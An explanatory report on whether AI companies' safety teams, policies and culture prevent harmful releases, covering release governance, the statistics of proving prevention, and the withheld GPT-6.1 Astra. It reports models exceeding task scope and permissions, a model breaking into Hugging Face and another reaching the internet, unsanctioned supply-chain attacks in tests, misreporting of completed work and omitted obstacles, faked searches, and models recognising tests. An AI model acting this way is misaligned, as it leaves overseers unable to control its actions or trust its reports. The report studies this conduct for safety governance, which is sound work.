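# Do internal safety teams and company culture prevent harmful AI releases?

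## What are internal safety teams, and how are they meant to stop a harmful release?

An internal safety team is a group of employees at an AI company who work to find, measure or reduce the harm its models could do. These models are usually large general-purpose systems like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Team members test models for dangerous abilities, build filters and monitoring systems, and report what they find to the managers who decide on a release. In the first version of its safety rules, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to research, evaluate, monitor and forecast risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved that team, and OpenAI denied it.

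Companies rely on two other safeguards alongside their teams. One is a published safety policy, which states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic (2026) dates its first policy to September 2023. Most of OpenAI's policy dates from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts such policies among the foundations of frontier AI law in California, New York and the European Union. Each company still writes its own policy and can change it.

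The third safeguard is safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine whether staff report dangers and whether managers act on them. It is the hardest of the three to describe precisely because most of it is never written down.

Each safeguard depends on the others. Without a policy that sets limits in advance, a team that finds something alarming has to argue about how much risk is acceptable, probably in the week before a launch. The policy in turn depends on the team to measure whether a model stays within those limits. Both depend on culture, because a tester who expects trouble for reporting bad news can soften a report in ways that no published rule will prevent.

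A safety policy depends mainly on its thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only basic technical training real help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

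OpenAI reserves this process for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to satisfy Californian and European law, has a lower threshold. It covers the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. When OpenAI published that document in May 2026, it described the older framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The company handles lesser harms through other processes, so a model can stay below every threshold described here and still hurt people.

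### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment is what most people would call the release. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

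Checks start early because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks). The company aspires to make this documentation a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power.

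OpenAI's formal release process uses two reports. Staff first run automated tests on the model, with the scores that would signal danger set in advance. They test a version that almost never refuses a request, to measure what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

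If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes changes. OpenAI's leadership receives the recommendation and makes the decision. With a major release, the company also publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards.

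Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical finding means halting further development of a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on a recent model, Astra, in August 2026 after finding that it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A hold is a decision to cancel, delay, restrict or change a release for safety reasons.

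### Four steps that must all succeed

Whatever the committees are called, the process has four steps. Someone detects the danger, the warning reaches a person with the authority to act, that person decides to act, and the company carries out the decision. This may mean holding the model back, adding a filter or cutting off some users' access.

A failure at any step is enough to let the harm through. The tests may miss an ability that users later discover. A clear result may be in an appendix that no executive reads. An executive may read the result and judge the risk worth taking. Or everyone may agree on a filter, but engineers install it on one version of the product and forget to install it on another.

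If each step worked 80% of the time, the chance that all four worked would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the company would miss more dangers than it stopped. The 80% figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. For all four steps to work 80% of the time, each would have to work about 95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, which probably isn't true. Commercial pressure from revenue, investors, customers and rivals to release sooner or spend less on safety could both shorten the testing and make executives less willing to hear the result. If half of all releases were calm, with every step working every time, and half were rushed, with each step working 60% of the time, each step would still work 80% of the time on average. The whole chain would work every time for the calm releases but only 13% of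 the time for the rushed ones, or about 56% overall. That is better than the 41% for independent steps, but it is worse for the dangerous models if they are also the ones a company is in a hurry to ship.

Adding a second route past a weak step helps, but only modestly. If a warning can travel by two independent routes that each work 80% of the time, that step's success rate rises to 96% and the whole chain's to about 49%.

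Channels for staff complaints are meant to provide such a route, though whether anyone uses them again depends on culture. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has more detailed rules. Staff can report breaches anonymously and choose between recipients. At least one of these is an executive outside the reporting line of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic also promises to protect anyone who reports a breach against retaliation, and to update the board on reports every quarter.

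### Advice, sign-off and veto

What a safety team can do at the third step depends on its power. If the team only advises, managers may go ahead regardless of its view. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a warning or recommendation from safety staff. A sign-off requirement means the release cannot proceed until a particular person or group approves it. A veto is the power to stop a release that others have approved or would approve.

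A release that requires sign-off cannot go ahead until someone approves it, whereas a release subject only to a veto goes ahead unless the veto holder objects. To object, the holder has to know about the problem and be willing to argue over it, so a veto works well only if the holder is well informed.

It also matters who appoints the people with the power to block a release. If a release needs an officer's signature but the chief executive can quickly replace that officer, the officer can delay the release but has little power to stop it.

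### Who decides at the three companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only an advisory role. OpenAI says that leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to deploy and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group.

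The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives, and at this level OpenAI does have something like a veto. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee's position became stronger that October, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the committee stays with the nonprofit parent and can require safety measures up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

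Two other conditions affect how independent that veto is. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that, within a year of the conversion, the committee's chair must be someone who does not sit on the for-profit company's board. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires that company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed the restructuring, regards this requirement as the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

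Outsiders cannot see how often a release decision reaches the committee. In its November 2026 account of the process, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, which does not commit it to either step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as overseeing risk management and urged the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The written rules may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

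Anthropic's arrangement is closer to a sign-off. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both review the report for final approval. They also make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. The officer's duties also include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. On a plain reading, the chief executive cannot complete the process alone. But neither the approval procedure nor the list of the officer's duties includes a rule for disagreements between the two, so it is unclear whether the officer could withhold approval if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

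In an ordinary decision, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer decide first, then promptly share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, separate from management, that elects members of the board. The procedure doesn't require the company to wait for a reply. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

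The Trust also has some say over external assessors, which are outside organisations with access to check a company's models or safety work. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

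Final authority is harder to identify at Google DeepMind. The company recently extended its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute, which gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and had a survey response from the company, still found it unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any safety body there has more than an advisory role. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind make decision-making authority clear and appoint an executive risk officer.

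## How could anyone tell that a harm was prevented?

The power to stop a release is useful only if it prevents harm, and prevented harm is hard to observe. When a company cancels a model because its safety team considers it too dangerous, there are no victims or records of misuse to examine. Anyone who says the team prevented a disaster is making a claim about what would have happened without the team.

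If a company releases model after model without a disaster, its safeguards may be good, its models may never have been dangerous enough to need them, or it may have been lucky. Harm may also have occurred without anyone connecting it to the company. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that developers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case they depend entirely on the people affected to report them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an international expert review of general-purpose AI, says it is often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harm.

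### Reliability as a non-event

Accident researchers met this problem long before AI companies did. In a 1987 article, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". His examples came from air traffic control and NASA, according to PSNet's summary of the article, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019). The psychologist James Reason explains in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* that reliability is dynamic because operators make small adjustments from moment to moment to keep a process within acceptable limits. It is a non-event because safe outcomes attract little or no attention. For example, an air traffic controller who keeps aircraft apart for a whole shift has no incident to report.

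Much of an internal safety team's work is probably invisible to outsiders. For example, a tester finds that a model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, engineers retrain it, and the launch goes ahead on schedule.

Weick argued that people see nothing when reliability is achieved, so they assume it is easier than it is and give little reward to those who achieve it (quoted in the blog post *Can safety be defined as reliability*). Repenning and Sterman made the same complaint in the title of their 2001 article on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. A manager deciding whether to keep a safety team can look up its salaries and the weeks of delay it caused, but has no comparable figure for the harm it prevented.

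Hospitals can partly tell whether they are preventing harm. *Doing No Harm* (Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, 2010) observes that administrators don't necessarily track when a patient doesn't fall. But it cites an estimate that 670,000 to 1.3 million patients fall in American hospitals each year, or 2% to 4% of all patients. Because falls are so common, a hospital that changes its routines can compare the rate of falls before and after, even though it will never know which patients it saved. This comparison is harder for AI companies, because they release far fewer models than hospitals admit patients and the harms that worry them most are rare.

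### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of releases lead to serious harm at a company without a safety team, and that a good team would cut this to 1%. If a company with a team has made 20 releases without serious harm, how much does that support the view that the team halves the risk rather than making no difference?

Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing harm if the safety team makes no difference, and a 1% chance if the team halves the risk. The probability of 20 clean releases in a row is then about 67% (0.98^20) with a useless team and about 82% (0.99^20) with one that works. The clean record is almost no evidence either way, because it is only about 1.2 times as probable if the team works as it is if the team is useless. Someone who began by giving each view a 50% chance should now give about 55% to the view that the team works.

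| Clean releases in a row | Probability if the team makes no difference (2% risk) | Probability if the team halves the risk (1% risk) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| 295 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 20 |

A likelihood ratio of 20 would take the same person from 50% to about 95%, but it requires about 295 clean releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from four OpenAI models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, roughly six releases a year, 295 releases would take about half a century.

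Even a company whose team halved the risk would have only a 5% chance of getting through 295 releases without serious harm. Each harmful release would halve the likelihood ratio, cancelling the effect of about 68 clean ones. Allowing for these setbacks, the company would need about 960 releases, on average, to reach a ratio of 20.

The calculation also treats every release as a separate trial with the same risk, which overstates how much the record shows. Successive models from one company share much of their training, filters and staff, so 20 similar releases provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. Newer models can also do more damage than the earlier ones in the record. And a count of releases leaves out harm that happens before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing.

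A clean record is much stronger evidence that a safety team prevents harm if releases would often cause serious harm without one. If serious harm would follow 20% of releases without a team and 1% with one, then 20 releases in a row without serious harm would be about 70 times as probable with the team as without it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how dangerous the models would have been without safeguards, which people disagree about.

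### The rule of three

Surgeons have a quick way to estimate how high the risk of a complication could be when none has occurred. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought it to surgeons' attention, in response to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

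The 3 comes from finding the highest true rate, *p*, at which *n* clean cases would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The probability of *n* clean cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 20 clean releases, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 cases, and the exact limit for 20 is 13.9%. A company with 20 clean releases could therefore still have about a one-in-seven chance of serious harm with each release. It would need about 300 clean releases to lower the limit to 1%.

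The 15% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, so critics of a company shouldn't quote it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the rule's pessimism, and that using the rule to compare interventions can give incoherent results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from whatever is already known about the risk, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". Assuming no prior knowledge still requires choosing a starting assumption, and that choice affects the result. For 20 clean releases, two standard choices give average estimates of 4.5% and 2.4%. With so short a record, most of the answer has to come from other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

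### Which cases become public

Outsiders learn about holds mainly from the companies, which choose which ones to publicise. This creates disclosure bias, which the examples so far have left out by assuming that outsiders know about every release and every harm. A hold can be good publicity, since it suggests both a responsible company and a powerful model. But a company has reason to keep quiet about a hold that is embarrassing or would reveal a product that rivals don't know about. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, lists companies' economic incentives among the obstacles to transparency. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that developers often keep key information proprietary.

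The press has the opposite bias. Reporters can interview people harmed by a chatbot, but they can learn about a model that was never released only if the company or an employee tells them. Public databases of AI incidents have the same bias. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the two most prominent, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, contain hundreds of incidents, drawn mainly from news and trade media. Both also accept reports from the public, but few people will know about a cancelled model.

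Reporting laws provide little evidence of prevented harms. Sidhu and colleagues compare how these laws define a reportable incident. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" in which harm has occurred. California's law is broader and includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone: a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. But this category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a company that cancels a model after its testers catch such behaviour would usually have nothing to report under this category.

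The public record can make a less careful company look more careful. In an invented example, Company A develops ten dangerous models, secretly stops nine, and releases the tenth, which makes the news. Company B also develops ten, stops one, and announces the hold in a blog post. It releases the other nine, but reporters trace harm to only one. The public record shows one failure and no holds for A, and one failure and one hold for B. B looks more careful, although it released nine times as many dangerous models. There is no reason to expect the flattering effect of publicized holds to cancel out the damaging effect of news coverage.

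### Five questions about a claimed prevention

Since the totals are so unreliable, it makes more sense to examine each claimed prevention separately. Five questions help.

1. Was a release planned? A company can't hold back a model that it never intended to release. A launch date, a customer contract or a draft announcement from before the warning would be good evidence of a plan.
2. Did internal staff find the problem first? If a customer, journalist or outside researcher found it, the internal team may deserve credit for the repair, but it failed to detect the danger.
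3. Did the finding change the decision? Releases are also late because a model performs badly or the company lacks computing power, and safety is a more flattering explanation. The most convincing evidence would be two dated records of the decision, one from before the finding and one from after, with different conclusions.
4. Was the change costly? A company that gives up nothing has shown little about what it would do under commercial pressure. Lost sales, or a delay while a rival launched, make it harder to dismiss the hold as publicity.
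5. Is there later evidence that the danger was real? This might come from further tests, or from a rival's release of a similar model without the same safeguard.

Reason describes a case that does well on all five, from heart surgery on a newborn. During the operation, the scrub nurse repeatedly told the team that a swab was missing, but the surgeon ignored her. After ten minutes she said the operation would have to stop because she would pass no more instruments. The surgeon then looked for the swab and found it pressing on the baby's right coronary artery. Nobody had noticed because a heart-lung machine was doing the heart's work.

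The operation was already under way when a member of the team found the problem, and her refusal changed what the surgeon did. Stopping heart surgery halfway through and defying a surgeon both carry risks. The swab was physical proof of the danger. Few AI cases are likely to have evidence this good.

Another of Reason's cases is more like a cancelled release. A surgeon learned from a scan that a baby had a rare arrangement of coronary arteries, one he had never successfully repaired. He asked a colleague with a better record to operate, and the operation succeeded. Handing over the operation was probably hard for him, because the professional culture expected a good consultant to cope with anything. Jane Carthey, who studied these operations, thought he had improved the chances of a safe outcome, but also wrote that he "may or may not have been successful" himself. The plan, the finding and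 the change of decision are all clear, but nobody can know whether the baby would have died if the first surgeon had operated.

He was still right to hand over the operation. Later evidence can help us judge whether a safeguard prevented harm, which is different from whether the decision was sensible. If a model has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, holding it back may be the right decision even though it will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten.

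Good answers to all five questions still leave two doubts. Another safeguard might have caught the problem anyway, just as the surgical team might have searched for the swab before closing the chest. And if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, the hold may have only delayed the harm.

### Near misses

Health services have tried to judge safety by more than past harm. *Developing and testing a framework to measure and monitor safety in healthcare* describes a framework by Charles Vincent and colleagues that shifts attention towards current performance, future risks and an organisation's resilience. When three organisations in Britain's National Health Service tried it, staff at every level were most comfortable with its question about past harm, which they could already answer with complaints data and infection rates.

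A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than actual harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that serious harm follows 1% of releases but staff catch a dangerous fault before 30% of them. Then 20 releases will produce, on average, six near misses to study and 0.2 cases of serious harm. *High-Reliability Health Care* reports that organisations with exceptional safety records value close calls for what they can learn from them, and are never satisfied with months or years without an accident.

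As of July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues knew of no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. They also list the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident as an unsolved problem. Automated monitoring would not be enough on its own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of cloud services running generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

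Counts of near misses would be easy to misread. If a company's count doubles, the company may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report. The details of each case are better evidence, especially a dated record of who noticed the fault, how close it came to reaching users and what the company changed.

### Tests before and after a change

Engineers can measure a filter's effect on a model's answers directly by asking the model the same thousand questions with and without the filter, then comparing the number of dangerous answers. They still don't know what people would have done with those answers.

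The main weakness is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of a model's work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a fix can look more effective in testing than it will be for users.

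Their own method largely avoids this problem. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. An automated grader then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool.

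### Predictions written down in advance

The counts from such a simulation are also forecasts, which the company can check by running the same grader on real conversations after release. A forecast written down before release is more convincing than an explanation given afterwards, because nobody can adjust it to fit what happened.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as pre-registered. The paper by Williams and colleagues gives a more exact account. The researchers updated their method after the model's release, then fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use. The test was therefore blind, but the final forecasts were not written down before release.

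The results were mixed. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for one of OpenAI's usual tests using difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

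One forecast was far too low. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the live product, and believe better engineering can remove most of them.

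They also found that their method would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This doesn't count as prevention under the five questions, because the model was released with the fault and the finding changed nothing. The finding does show that the method can detect a new kind of misbehaviour, though only one that was fairly common. OpenAI says it has already used insights from these simulations in deployment decisions, but its announcement doesn't identify a decision that changed.

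Forecasts could provide stronger evidence of prevention if companies published two for each release, one with a safety fix and one without it. Suppose a company predicts 30 bad replies per 100,000 without the fix and 3 with it, publishes both numbers, and then releases the fixed model. If the real rate is close to 3, and the method was accurate for earlier models released without such fixes, there is some reason to trust the forecast of 30 too. At those rates, the fix would have prevented about 27,000 bad replies out of 100 million.

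### Comparisons between companies

Comparing companies with strong and weak safety teams is a poor test of whether the teams prevent harm, because the companies differ in too many other ways. A company with ten times as many users as another will probably have more incidents even if its models are safer. A company with more dangerous models may also hire more safety staff, which would make safety teams look as if they caused harm.

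Testing every company's models on the same conversations would remove some of these differences. Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's own models, using 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in real use about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Outsiders could run the same test on any company's models, but WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers don't know whether the test works as well for other companies' models.

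This approach works best for common misbehaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI still relies on experts who try to provoke such failures.

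## Which releases have companies held back on safety grounds?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, after staff tested it weeks before launch and found faults. Few cases come as close to what a safety team is meant to achieve.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It didn't reliably stay within the scope of its task and permissions, and it didn't properly report its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Journal also reported that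 the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and at times gave a false account of what it had and hadn't done.

The two faults are worse together than apart. Suppose a user lets the model work unattended on a company's files, and it deletes a folder it had no permission to touch. The user can restore the folder that afternoon if the model reports the deletion, but otherwise may not find out until someone needs the folder.

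Jain attributed the problem partly to a trade-off. OpenAI wants its models to keep going when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models, which Jain described as an improvement on "laziness". But sometimes the difficulty is that the user hasn't given permission, and a model that has learned to get past obstacles may try to proceed without it.

### How well the GPT-6.1 Astra case holds up

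There is good evidence that OpenAI planned to release the model and that its own staff found the problem. The Journal reported that the model was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI then confirmed the decision to hold it back.

It is harder to say how much the company gave up. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* called it a cancellation, but added that OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is what the first stage of training produces, before a company teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. OpenAI therefore lost a launch and some of the later training, but kept the base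 model. Jain said the company would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

OpenAI also had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days, and OpenAI withheld only the Astra version of GPT-6.1. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale by the time OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which compares GPT-6.1 Sol's prices with its successor's. The next version of Astra, GPT-6.2, has a system card dated 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

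A few weeks can still matter in this market. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. If GPT-6.1 Astra offered even part of that gain, OpenAI kept a noticeably better product from its customers. No one has published an estimate of the lost sales.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the best available evidence of whether OpenAI used the time to fix the faults, and it is only partly encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. But the card's "Blocker Deception" section reports that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

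Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so we can only infer how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on staying within scope, OpenAI has probably reversed most of the decline there. On honest reporting, GPT-6.2 Astra is still worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one way, and it may or may not be better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

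So in November OpenAI released a model with a milder or narrower form of a fault it had cited as a reason for cancelling a model in September. That may have been reasonable, since a small regression needn't justify a second cancellation. But Jain gave no number for the "bar", so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar or a lower one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi judges the results more harshly. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and keeping models aligned to become harder, so he takes level scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

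The nearest thing to outside evidence that the danger was real comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. Before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it through simulated hacking exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests GPT-6 Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds, and it sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope and took it anyway.

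The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, if GPT-6 Astra overstepped this often and OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-6.1 Astra was worse, they had good reason to worry. The result also makes it harder to understand why GPT-6 Astra met the bar a few weeks earlier.

### Other reasons to cancel it

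The most serious doubt about this case is that a company with no safety team might also have cancelled the release, once its own engineers had used the agent for a while. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers might have abandoned it within days. The cancellation is decent evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a fault before launch. It is weaker evidence that safety staff can win an argument against commercial staff, since both may have wanted the same thing this time.

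The October launch may also have been at risk already. On 20 September a different OpenAI model got out onto the internet during training, and the company stopped training and testing its most powerful models until 1 October. If the stoppage covered GPT-6.1 Astra, staff had little time to repair it for an October launch.

Pressure from the White House is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but CBS News reports that Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears about AI a "hoax". Pressure from the states was more direct. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and used chief executive Sam Altman's own support for a slowdown against him.

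OpenAI would have looked foolish if it had called for a slowdown and then launched a model that its own researchers had found more deceptive than the last. Outside pressure probably made the finding harder to ignore, which helps explain why the company acted on it. But the safety team still mattered, because the company would not have faced this embarrassment if its researchers hadn't found the deception.

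Publicity explains this decision less well than it explains the cases that follow. OpenAI held its annual developer conference the next day. It has unveiled products there before, so a cancelled model would be odd publicity for the event. The faults were also unflattering, since a company gains much less from admitting that its model misleads people about the work it does than from boasting that the model is too powerful to release.

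### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused model training in the summer and autumn of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A later pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days and was over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

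| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and a need for stronger security and monitoring | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same, plus a demand for more evidence that its models were aligned | OpenAI |
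| 7 August to 3 September | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | Tests suggesting Critical ability in cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | A research model's access to the internet | The Tribune |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that the summer pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety. The pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, which weakens it as evidence of prevention. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its 1 September post describes a two-week pause after the incident to harden its training systems. By the post's more specific account, the pause was at least partly a response to harm.

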